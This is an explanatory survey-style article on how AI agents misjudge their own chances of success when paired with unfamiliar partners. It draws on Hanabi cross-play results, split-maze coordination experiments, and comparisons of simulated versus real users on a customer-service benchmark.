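# Miscalibrated self-assessment in AI agents deployed alongside unfamiliar partners

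## What self-assessment means when the partner is new

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions. Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), and many depend on a partner to finish a task, such as a customer who wants a flight changed, a programmer who knows what the code is for, or a second agent with a different part of the work. Self-assessment is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to succeed. The agent may state this estimate as a number or only imply it by starting a task without asking for help.

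An agent's estimate of its own ability reflects the partners it worked with in training and testing. The estimate can be badly wrong when a new partner behaves differently, and people who rely on the agent may then give it tasks it will probably fail.

### The basic terms

A partner is a person or other agent whose behaviour affects whether the agent's task succeeds. Users are partners too, because a booking assistant cannot change the right flight if the customer gives the wrong date. A partner is unfamiliar if its behaviour is unlike anything in the agent's training or testing. A new customer who answers questions much as earlier customers did is therefore familiar, while a well-known model running under new instructions may be unfamiliar.

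A success forecast is the probability an agent assigns to completing a task, whether before, during or after the attempt. Forecasts are calibrated when they match observed success rates, so that about 70% of tasks forecast at 70% succeed. Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail.

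An agent can discriminate well and still be overconfident. Suppose it succeeds at half its tasks, and forecasts a 90% chance of success for each task in that half and 80% for each of the others. Its discrimination is perfect, because every success had a higher forecast than every failure. But its mean forecast is 85%, so it is overconfident by 35 points. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested LLMs working alone on programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not.

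### Why a new partner changes the forecast

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its tasks with partner A, whom it knows from testing, and in 40% of equally hard tasks of the same kind with partner B, whom it has never met. The agent always forecasts an 80% chance of success. This forecast is calibrated while the agent works only with A. If half its tasks in deployment are with B, it succeeds in 60% overall and is overconfident by 20 percentage points, even though its skill at the task has not changed.

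The reason is that the chance of success depends on both the task and the partner. A forecast learned from past outcomes without regard to partner is an average over the partners in those outcomes, weighted by each one's share of the tasks. Partner shift, a difference between the mix of partners in training or testing and the mix in deployment, changes the true average but not the forecast. In the example, the forecast is 0.8 and the success rate with B is 0.4. If a share q of the tasks is with B, the overall success rate is 0.8 − 0.4q and the overconfidence is 0.4q. When one task in ten is with B, the forecast is 40 percentage points too high on those tasks but only 4 points too high overall, which few evaluators would spot.

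An agent can be calibrated overall but wrong about each partner. An agent that had learned from an equal mix of A and B, and always forecast 60%, would be calibrated on that mix, but it would underrate its chances with A by 20 points and overrate them with B by 20. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration as a marginal property, one that holds in aggregate over all the cases that share a forecast. It also defines a stricter condition for agents that exchange forecasts, which requires one agent's probabilities to stay correct within each group of cases that share the other agent's forecast. Grouping the cases by partner gives the equivalent test for partner shift. An agent that forecast 80% with A and 40% with B would pass this test, and would stay calibrated whatever the mix, as long as neither partner's behaviour changed.

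The agent's forecast is 40 points too high with B whether or not we count working with B as a skill in itself. If we do, the agent is simply less able than its test results suggested. That is a fair description, and much work on training agents for new partners starts from it. But a developer who cannot make the agent any better with B may still be able to make it forecast 40%.

Recorded games of Hanabi show how much the partner can matter. In this cooperative card game, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and rely on hints to choose safe plays. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analyses games from an earlier experiment that randomly assigned people to one of three AI partners in each game. For every card a person played, Fukushima and colleagues calculated the probability of failure from the visible cards and the literal content of the hints.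 That probability was similar with all three partners, at 38% to 41%. The actual failure rate ranged from 14.4%, with a partner that chose its hints by reasoning about intent, to 34.4%, with one that did not. The contrast with the weaker partner also held when comparing games played by the same person, so differences in skill between players are unlikely to explain it.

These players were not asked for forecasts. The calculation represents a forecaster that ignores its partner's habits, and here it was too pessimistic by about 6 to 24 points, depending on the partner.

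### Failing to notice, to revise or to act

An agent that meets B with a forecast of 80% can go wrong at different points. It may not notice that B differs from A, so its partner model, its assumption about how its partner acts, still describes A. It may notice the difference, and even say so, but leave the forecast at 80%. Or it may lower the forecast to 40% but still accept the same tasks and tell B the same things about how they will turn out.

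| | Registers that B differs from A | Forecast with B | Actions and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to notice | No | 80% | As with A |
| Failure to revise | Yes | 80% | As with A |
| Failure to act | Yes | 40% | As with A |

The agent succeeds in 40% of its tasks with B in every row, so an evaluator cannot distinguish the rows from a log of successes alone. Adding the forecasts lets the evaluator identify a failure to act. Distinguishing a failure to notice that the partner is unusual from a failure to revise the forecast also requires some record of what the agent inferred about its partner. These two failures need different fixes, since better detection of unusual partners does not help an agent that already detects them but does not revise its forecast.

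*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) shows that agents can identify a disruptive teammate without their team's output clearly recovering. Four LLM agents had three minutes to cook and serve soups in a simulated kitchen, and one of them had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. In one condition, that agent promised one thing in the team chat and did another. Its teammates eventually identified it as the problem in 90% of episodes, and the team's output recovered. In another condition, it left half-finished items on inconvenient tables. Its teammates took about 30 moves longer to remark on this and eventually identified it in 97% of episodes, but output showed no clear recovery. The study did not ask the agents to forecast their success, so they may have kept expecting to do well, or they may have expected trouble and had no remedy for it.

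Evidence on how agents revise their self-assessments comes mainly from agents working alone. Barkan and colleagues offered each LLM nine contracts in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. They picked tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving, and the results of earlier contracts stayed in its context. GPT-4.1's forecasts of its own success hardly moved and its profit stayed near zero, while some other models lowered their forecasts and earned more. All the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, so bad decisions in that setting came mostly from bad forecasts. This is an argument for fixing the forecasts first.

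The same may not hold with a partner. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) measures a "belief-action gap" between what an agent infers about its partner and what the agent then does. Two agents in that study predicted their partner's behaviour with accuracies at most 0.01 apart, yet one had a consistently smaller gap, meaning it made more use of what it inferred. An agent might handle beliefs about its own chances differently from these beliefs about its partner's behaviour.

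### Where the question comes from

Research on new partners and research on self-assessment developed separately. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged AI researchers to build an agent that could work well with teammates it had never met. Working with a partner without having trained or agreed on conventions together is called ad hoc teamwork. In the paper's formal version of the challenge, a score depends on both the task and the set of agents performing it, which is also why an agent's forecast of its own performance goes out of date when its partner changes. To compare two candidate agents, an evaluator samples a task, draws a competent team at random, removes one member and tries each candidate in its place. The candidate with the higher total score after many rounds is the better ad hoc teammate.

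Stone and colleagues wanted such an agent to be good at assessing what others can do, especially in relation to its own abilities, but in their procedure the agent never predicts how well it will do. Most later work omits this prediction too. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) divides the field into four subtasks: representing knowledge, modelling teammates, selecting actions and adapting to changes. The list does not include predicting one's own success, though an agent that models its teammates well has much of what it would need to do so.

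Zero-shot coordination is a closely related problem with stricter conditions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define it for agents that train separately and then have to play together once, with no time to learn about each other. In their simplest example, two agents each pick one of ten identical levers and score a point if they pick the same one. Strangers can only guess, so they match one time in ten, while a pair that trained together could match every time. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, think the name "ad hoc teamwork" suggests team sports too strongly. They call the topic cooperating with novel partners, which also covers strangers whose goals conflict with the agent's own.

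Self-assessment came from robotics. *Can you do this?* (2020) distinguishes the conversations a person might have with a robot before, during and after a task, since each requires the robot to examine itself in a different way. The robot in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) ran 100 simulations of each navigation task and used the scores to report its confidence to its human teammate on a five-step scale from very bad to very good. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2025), Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues proposed a fuller framework in which a machine judges its competence from five factors, including the expected outcome, the quality of its world model and its past experience. They excluded multi-agent systems in a footnote but added that some of the concepts might transfer. Work on self-assessment continues in *iAm.md*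 (2026), where an LLM agent uses a document about the robot it controls to judge which requests that robot can carry out.

### Forecasts in one set of studies, new partners in another

Most of the evidence on LLM agents is divided in the same way. Some studies, like that of Barkan and colleagues, collect forecasts without involving a partner. Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested coding agents whose true success rates were between 22% and 35%, and all of them overestimated their success. When experimenters do include a partner, they may keep it the same throughout. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) reports confidence measurements for two models on a customer-service benchmark, with the same LLM always playing the customer.

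Other studies change the partner and record only performance. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixes different LLMs in teams that play Hanabi. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the LLM that plays the customer with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also examines whether simulated users are reliable stand-ins for real ones.

No study of LLM teams published by early December 2026 seems to both collect an agent's forecasts of its own success with familiar and unfamiliar partners and score the two sets separately, though a few come close. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, ask each agent for its confidence after every action, but the question is about the team's shared understanding of the task rather than the agent's own success. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) specifies the partner's behaviour in 324 scenarios and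 tests how much the agent relies on that partner. Shi and colleagues have pairs of agents exchange probabilities about the next step through a maze, but they compare ways of communicating rather than familiar and unfamiliar partners.

The closest work is probably *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, by Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026). They trained one LLM agent to answer part of a question and report the probability that its answer was correct. A second agent learned to use these reports to finish the question and give a probability for the final answer. When the researchers removed only the first agent's probability from the report at test time, accuracy on questions that require searching several documents fell from 59% to 50%. The second agent's forecasts also got worse, with their Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome) rising from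 0.19 to 0.30. Forecasting 50% for every question would have scored 0.25.

This is a small partner shift, since the second agent had trained only with a partner that stated its confidence. The Brier score does not show whether the forecasts were too high or just poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The partner was also still largely familiar, because both agents started from the same base model, Qwen3-8B, and kept fixed roles. Fan and colleagues leave teams built from different model families to future work.

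## Testing the agent with other agents it has not met

Pairing an agent with other agents is the easiest way to test how it performs with new partners, because a developer can run thousands of trials without recruiting people. Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself, while cross-play pairs it with an agent trained or built separately. A cross-play table has a row for each agent and a column for each partner, and each cell holds the pair's success rate or average score.

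### Building the table

A useful table includes the agent itself, copies that the developer has retrained from a different random starting point (a new "seed"), and agents of other designs. The developer should leave some partners out until the agent and its forecasts are final. An invented row for the agent in the running example might look like this:

| Partner | When the developer tests with it | Success rate |
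|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | During development | 85% |
| A retrained copy | During development | 82% |
| A, another design | During development | 80% |
| C, another design | During development | 60% |
| B, another design | Only at the end | 40% |

The agent always forecasts an 80% chance of success. Its average success rate with the four development partners is 77%, so it looks overconfident by only 3 percentage points, but with B it is overconfident by 40.

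B has to stay out of development because a partner stops being unfamiliar once the developer has adjusted the agent to suit it. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate human Hanabi players. They host these agents on their own server so that other researchers can test with them without having a copy to train on.

Held-out partners need to behave differently from the training partners, and a new random seed does not guarantee this. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) studied teams that mix several of a developer's agents with several unfamiliar agents. They produced the unfamiliar agents with five learning algorithms, used one team from each algorithm for training, and kept teams from other seeds for the test. They also checked that teams from different seeds and different algorithms had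 learned incompatible ways of coordinating. Both training methods they tested this way scored lower with unseen teammates than with training teammates. Results were similar when they held out whole algorithms instead of seeds, which is closer to meeting an agent from another company.

For a team of M agents, Wang and colleagues ran 128 trials with one of the developer's agents, 128 with two, and so on up to M − 1, and averaged the results. A forecaster should keep the results for each number separate, since an agent may do well with one unfamiliar partner on the team and badly with three.

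The number of partners matters as much as the number of tasks. Twenty-five tasks with each partner are enough to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 40%, while distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 300. But extra tasks with one partner don't show how well the agent will do with another. If success rates vary between partners with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over five partners has a standard error of about 9 points, however many tasks each partner does. With twenty partners, the standard error is about 4.5 points. These figures assume that the developer drew the partners at random from those the agent will meet, which is rarely possible.

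Filling in the other rows also helps show why B did poorly with this agent. If B does well with most others, the pairing is the cause, and training with more varied partners may help. Such training probably won't help if B does badly with everyone.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Much of what researchers know about cross-play comes from the card game Hanabi. A team scores one point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, and under the usual rules it scores zero if it makes three wrong plays. Agents trained by self-play can average about 24. Many rely on private conventions, which are meanings that develop during one training run and that agents from other runs do not share. For example, a hint that a card is green literally reveals only its colour, but it also means "play this card" if both players have learned to hint a colour only when the card is playable. Some agents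 appear to use codes that ignore the literal content, so a red hint might mean "play your second card".

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a self-play method, averaged 23.97 points in two-player self-play but 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs of the same method.

An earlier method, Other-Play, trains agents so that swapping arbitrary labels, such as the names of the colours, makes no difference to their play. This prevents agents from giving red a private meaning, but other conventions remain. In three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 in teams of three separately trained agents. They scored 12.18 in teams that included a bot trained to imitate human players.

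Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. During training, the agent estimates the hidden cards as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen every move so far. It then picks its own move on the assumption that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. The value of a move *a* is therefore

Q(a) = Σ P(s | observations, π₀) × V(s, a, π₁),

where the sum runs over the possible hidden states *s*, and V is the expected score from making move *a* in state *s* and following π₁ afterwards. If π₀ plays at random, a partner's choice of move carries no hidden message, and the agent learns to use only what the hints literally reveal. This is level 1. Training again with the level 1 policy as π₀ gives level 2, which assumes that partners make sensible moves and share useful facts, and so on upwards.

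Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Agents trained by self-play learn to use the lamp as a code for the pet and score 10 with their own partner. But about half of the training runs produce one code and the rest produce its opposite, so pairs from different runs score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 with partners from any run. A self-play agent that used its score with its own partner to predict its score with partners from other runs would expect 10 points and get about 0 on average.

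The three-player Hanabi scores show the same change:

| Training method | Copies of itself | Separately trained copies | Bot imitating humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Level 4 lost almost nothing with separately trained copies, but still scored 9 points less with the human-like bot. Part of that drop reflects the bot's own weakness, as it averaged only 17.46 in self-play. The two results also differ because off-belief learning leads every run to nearly the same policy. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and training setting, the method has a single solution. The agents are therefore better partners for one another, but a retrained copy is almost useless as an unfamiliar partner.

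### When the test partners are too alike

An agent can score well with separately trained copies of itself and still fail with a stranger, so a developer could easily miss the problem. In two-player games, Other-Play agents scored 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 with separately trained copies. Most of these agents point out playable cards by hinting their rank, and when Hu and colleagues built a partner that hints colour instead, the score fell to 4.05. A colour-based agent had appeared by chance in only one of twelve runs in the original Other-Play experiments. At that rate, a developer who tested with four retrained copies would have about a 70% chance of never encountering one.

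Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, found the same pattern with another learning method. They trained five Rainbow agents separately and paired them in every combination. All the pairs scored between 18 and 19.5, and one agent scored higher with each of the other four than with itself. When they paired the five agents with seven bots that follow simple hand-written rules, the average scores fell to between 3.7 and 4.7.

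Those averages include one bot that plays at random and one designed to play badly, and almost no agent scores with either. Without them, the Rainbow agents average between 5.2 and 6.5. The other five bots score between 10 and 17 with one another, so they were competent enough that a good partner could have scored much higher with them.

Canaan and colleagues also trained a Rainbow agent with all seven bots. It averaged 10.38 with them and 5.62 with a copy of itself. An agent can therefore score higher with other agents than in self-play. If an agent has trained only with other designs, its own copy may be an unfamiliar partner.

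### Language models in Hanabi

Self-play scores seem to predict mixed-team scores with less error for LLMs. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* teamed one Grok-3-mini agent with o4-mini agents (both 2025 models), and each agent had to keep its own notes on the state of the game. In self-play, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3, and the mixed teams scored between the two. With only a fifth of the turns, Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. Using either model's self-play score to forecast the mixed team's score would have given an error of less than 4 points, compared with about 12 for Other-Play agents with the human-like bot.

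LLMs may cooperate more easily because they have learned from a lot of human text, including text about games. But the experiment covers only one pair of models, and the study calls its evidence preliminary. The scoring also differed, in that LLM teams kept their points after a third wrong play, while the trained agents' teams dropped to zero. This can matter a lot when partners misread each other. In the human–AI games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, the average score was 7.2 if a third mistake cancelled the points and 12.1 if it did not. Some of the LLMs' apparent advantage may therefore come from more lenient scoring.

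### How often plays fail with each partner

Failure rates for single plays avoid the scoring problem. The table compares Fukushima and colleagues' failure rates for each kind of pair with the rates predicted from literal information alone. Of the three AI partners, Full and Intentional reason about intent when choosing hints, and Outer does not.

| Who plays the card | Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
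|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| Person | Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| Person | Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Person | Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Rule-based AI | Rule-based AI | 8.0% | 8.6% |

People paired with any of the three AIs failed in 22.7% of their plays, about four times as often as people paired with each other. This comparison is not entirely fair because the human pairs came from an enthusiasts' website whose community publishes a system of conventions, and two participants made more than half of the human plays with AI partners. Comparisons between the AI partners are more reliable because they were assigned at random. When a person played a card right after receiving a hint, the play failed 7.6% of the time with the AI partner Full and 30.8% with Outer.

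Plays of cards that no hint had pointed to show what happens when a convention is missing. In human pairs, these plays failed 22% of the time, far below the 69% predicted from the literal information. With AI partners, they failed 84% of the time, above the predicted 72%. Perhaps people habitually took the absence of a hint, or a hint about another card, as a signal that the AI had not intended. Such plays were rare, at about 5% of the total in both settings.

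The rule-based AIs failed less often than people playing with AI partners, mainly because the AIs took fewer risks. In 82% of their plays, the visible cards and hints already guaranteed success. A developer who tested only pairs of such agents would see few failures and learn little about how a person would read the same hints. Learning that requires tests with real users, which the next section covers.

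### Half a maze each

Hanabi restricts players to a few kinds of hint, so an agent cannot ask what its partner means. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *The Collaboration Gap*. They tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes, most of which the models could at least partly solve alone. In the paired version, each agent received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns but had to agree on every move. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the conversation.

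The score measures how much of the distance to the goal a pair covers. If the shortest route is *a* steps long and the pair's last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, the score is (a − b)/a. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route gets 0.75, and one that ends up farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

Davidson and colleagues separated the difficulty of cooperating from the difficulty of handling a divided map. They tested a single agent with the full map, a single agent with both half-maps, and two copies of the same model with one half-map each. About half the models solved the full map almost every time. Dividing the map significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models, and adding a partner, even an identical copy, lowered the scores of nearly every model. These models are no longer current, so the size of the drop is probably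 out of date, but the same comparison works for any agent and any task with information to divide.

Some failures had simple causes. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one agent gave positions as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. Neither noticed the mismatch at first because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in both systems.

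With two different models, the result also depended on which one spoke first. The pair of o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 ± 0.04 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 ± 0.06 when GPT-4.1-mini did (95% margins). When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system and stated where the route began. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style and planned only a step or two ahead. Averaging the two orders would give 0.70 and hide this difference, so a cross-play table needs a separate cell for each order, or at least a random choice of who starts.

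Pairing a strong model with a weaker one usually gave a lower score than pairing it with a copy of itself. A mixed pair could even score lower than the weaker model did with its own copy. For example, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and GPT-4.1-mini both did better with copies of themselves than with each other. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite also gained nothing from being paired with the stronger GPT-4.1, but it did well with Gemini-2.5-flash, a model from its own family.

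After adjusting for differences in strength, the odds of a disagreement were also about 40% lower in pairs of identical models than in mixed pairs. Self-play therefore gives an agent less practice at settling disagreements, and gives an evaluator less evidence of whether the agent can settle them.

A good opening made up for much of the difference between models. When o3 sent the first message and a weaker model then replaced it, two copies of the weaker model scored substantially higher than they did unaided. Bringing in o3 after the weaker models had talked for several turns helped less. If an agent updates its forecast during a conversation, the first few messages are probably useful evidence.

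### Measuring each agent alone

Salahshour (2026), in *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence*, shows that how well a pair of agents will do cannot in general be calculated from tests of each agent alone. Such a calculation would reduce the number of tests needed, because the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, or 380 if order matters. The study uses classifiers, which are programs that assign an object to a category, rather than conversational agents. Two classifiers see different parts of an object, and each sends a message of a few bits to a receiver that names the category. The pair is worthwhile if it beats the better classifier sending a longer message alone.

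Salahshour's simplest example is a yes-or-no question. Both classifiers see the same clue, which is wrong with probability ε, and each also sees a private bit that looks like a coin toss. With probability ρ the two bits are linked, so that they differ when the clue is wrong and match when it is right. Otherwise they are independent. A single bit is worthless, so each classifier alone is right with probability 1 − ε, whatever the value of ρ. Together, the bits can reveal errors in the clue. With two bits of messages in total, the largest possible gain from pairing is

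G = ½ (ρ − (1 − 2ε)),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the clue is wrong 10% of the time, so each classifier is right 90% of the time. The pair does no better than either classifier alone if ρ is 0.8 or less, gains 5 points if ρ is 0.9, and makes no mistakes if ρ is 1. Testing each classifier separately could not distinguish these cases, even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated, because its own results are identical in all of them.

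On real data, measuring classifiers separately led to bad choices of partners. One rule predicted how well pairs of classifiers would sort encyclopedia text into 219 topics, assuming that their answers were independent given the true topic. It picked 64 pairs and predicted that they would beat the single classifier by an average of 1.69 points, but all 64 did worse than the single classifier, by an average of 6.18 points.

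The evidence that joint measurements do better in practice is weaker. Salahshour tested teams of three to five body-worn sensors on four people, then predicted whether the teams would beat a single sensor on four new people. He correctly predicted five losses and one gain, but always predicting a loss would have been right five times out of six. The predicted gain was 4.82 points, while the actual gain was 0.04.

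Joint measurement also takes a lot of data when the gain is small. In the yes-or-no example with a true gain of 5 points, a test that required statistical evidence of an advantage approved the pair 6% of the time with 32 shared examples and 90% of the time with 512. Agents that can talk to each other may find and repair a mismatch that agents limited to fixed messages cannot, so their errors may differ in size. But their results from working alone still need not contain any information about how they will work together.

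### What a forecaster can take from the table

A high solo score is evidence that the agent can do the task alone, and a high self-play score is evidence that it can also work with a partner that shares its habits. Neither score puts an upper or lower limit on the agent's success with B or shows how much its success varies between partners, which a forecaster needs to know before meeting a new partner.

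A cross-play table gives some idea of that variation if the forecaster counts designs instead of copies. In the invented table, the agent and its retrained copy are one design, with an average success rate of about 84%. The forecaster can leave out each design in turn and predict its result from the average of the other two. These predictions are about 14 points too low for the agent's own design, about 8 points too low for A, and 22 points too high for C. The average of all three designs is about 75%, which is 35 points too high for B. Three designs are too few to predict B's result, but the 22-point error for C is a reason not to forecast 80% with confidence for a partner the agent has never met.

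## Testing the agent with real users

Developers mostly train and test customer-facing agents with simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person. Training by trial and error takes thousands of conversations, and developers want to repeat the tests after every change to the agent. People are too slow and expensive for that, and their behavior varies from one test to the next.

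Moving from simulated users to people changes the agent's partners, so forecasts fitted to results with simulated users can be too high or too low with people.

### Replacing the simulator with a person

The most direct evidence on the size of this error comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a simulated user has a written brief that the agent can't see. In one, the user wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. The agent has to get these details from the user, find the order, follow the shop's policy and make the change. A program then checks whether the final database is correct and whether the agent gave the user all the information the task required.

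The scoring does not depend on who the user is, so researchers can give the same brief to a person without changing the agent or the scoring. Two studies did this in early 2026.

| | *Lost in Simulation* | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline |
| People | Nine groups, most of about 40, in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451 in the US |
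| Success with simulated users | 50% | Up to 77.8%, depending on the simulator |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |

The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's measured success rate. On all 115 retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent in *Lost in Simulation* succeeded 67.0% of the time when Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested 31 simulators, and most of the general-purpose models among them gave the agent a higher success rate than people did. An agent that used the most lenient one to predict its success rate with the study's participants would overestimate it by 14 percentage points.

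Errors on individual tasks can be larger than the averages suggest. *Lost in Simulation* first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then picked three tasks at each success level from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average in the table is exactly 50%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% on tasks that had succeeded in three of five runs.

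Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect, since a task that fails five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth attempt with the same user. Selection is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the average for all retail tasks was about 68%, so more simulated runs would probably have raised the 60% figure.

### An "ECE" that does not score forecasts

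Both studies summarise these differences in a number they call expected calibration error, or ECE. They group the tasks by difficulty and calculate

ECE = Σ w_b × |h_b − s_b|,

where h_b is the success rate with people at difficulty level b, s_b is the rate with simulated users, and w_b is the share of tasks at that level. The name normally refers to a score for stated probabilities, but no forecast by the agent enters this formula. An agent that forecast 99% for every task would get the same value as one that made no forecasts. A clearer name is the simulation gap.

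For the US participants in *Lost in Simulation*, the simulation gap was 15.1 points, although the overall success rates with simulated and real users differed by less than 5. Underestimates on some tasks cancelled overestimates on others in the average, but not in the gap. A forecast based on the simulated average would have looked nearly calibrated, while task-by-task forecasts from the same simulations would have been much less accurate.

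Even a perfect simulator would not score zero, because different groups of people get different results. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the gap between groups of participants was 8.1 points. It was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the simulated user and 17.2 with GPT-5.1. These values are not comparable with the 15.1, because that study set its difficulty levels from the average over all its simulators.

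### How simulated users behave

Simulated users are more polite and forthcoming than people. One task in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* involves a customer who wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed just a name and postcode when asked for them, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and finished in three turns. The table shows how often some of these habits appeared in the user's turns across all tasks.

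| Share of the user's turns with | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because they rely on matching words and phrases. But they are consistent with the higher success rates, since an agent has less to work out when the user volunteers the details and goes along with its mistakes.

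The causes of failure differ too. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. It attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone and 40.0% to the user alone. For failures with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who read only the simulated failures would therefore learn little about the most common cause of failure with people.

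Paid participants following a brief also differ from real customers. They may forget a request that a real customer would care about, which would make the human success rate too low. On the other hand, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* includes only conversations where an LLM judged that the participant followed the brief responsibly, a check real customers don't face.

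### Simulators trained on human conversations

Telling a simulator to act more like a person does not reliably help. The same researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to the participants', but the simulation gap grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

Newer simulators learn from recorded conversations instead. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict what a human user would write next. They then trained it on 2,155 conversations in which users explained why they wrote each message, and rewarded it for 13 realistic habits, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by an unstated standard. The model's simulation gap on τ-bench was 0.069, about the same as the gap between two groups of people. The gap was 0.135 for Osim-8B, an earlier purpose-built simulator, and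 0.188 for GPT-5.5.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. Phan and colleagues trained a smaller model in the same way, and its gap was 0.137, no better than Osim-8B. They also report the same human success rate, 63.6%, for a GPT-5.5 agent as was reported earlier for GPT-5.2. If they reused the earlier human conversations, some of the differences they measured come from the change of agent.

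In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) convert recorded conversations into written instructions that any LLM can follow when it plays a user. Their method can also generate instructions for invented users. They compared the results with 483 human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played invented users, the error in the success rate fell from 21 points to 12. With Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 21 to 32, and with GPT 5.4 Mini it hardly changed.

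Both simulators learned from what people wrote, not from how often the agent succeeded, so a match between its success rates with simulated and real users is a by-product of more human-like behaviour, and such behaviour does not always produce one. Kantharuban and Mueller also tested PPol, a rival method that searches for personas that make conversations look human. With GPT 5.4 Mini, PPol's conversations were the hardest for an LLM judge to tell from human ones, but the error in the success rate was 22 points, compared with 9 when the model had no persona. Developers who want to use simulated tests to predict how an agent will do with real users therefore have to check the simulated success rates against human ones, however natural the conversations seem.

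### Success rates for different users

An agent's success rate with people is an average over different kinds of user. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the latter group had only 22 people. The simulated rate of 50% would have been a good forecast for the Standard English speakers but about 11 points too high for the others. Differences between young participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were small and not statistically significant.

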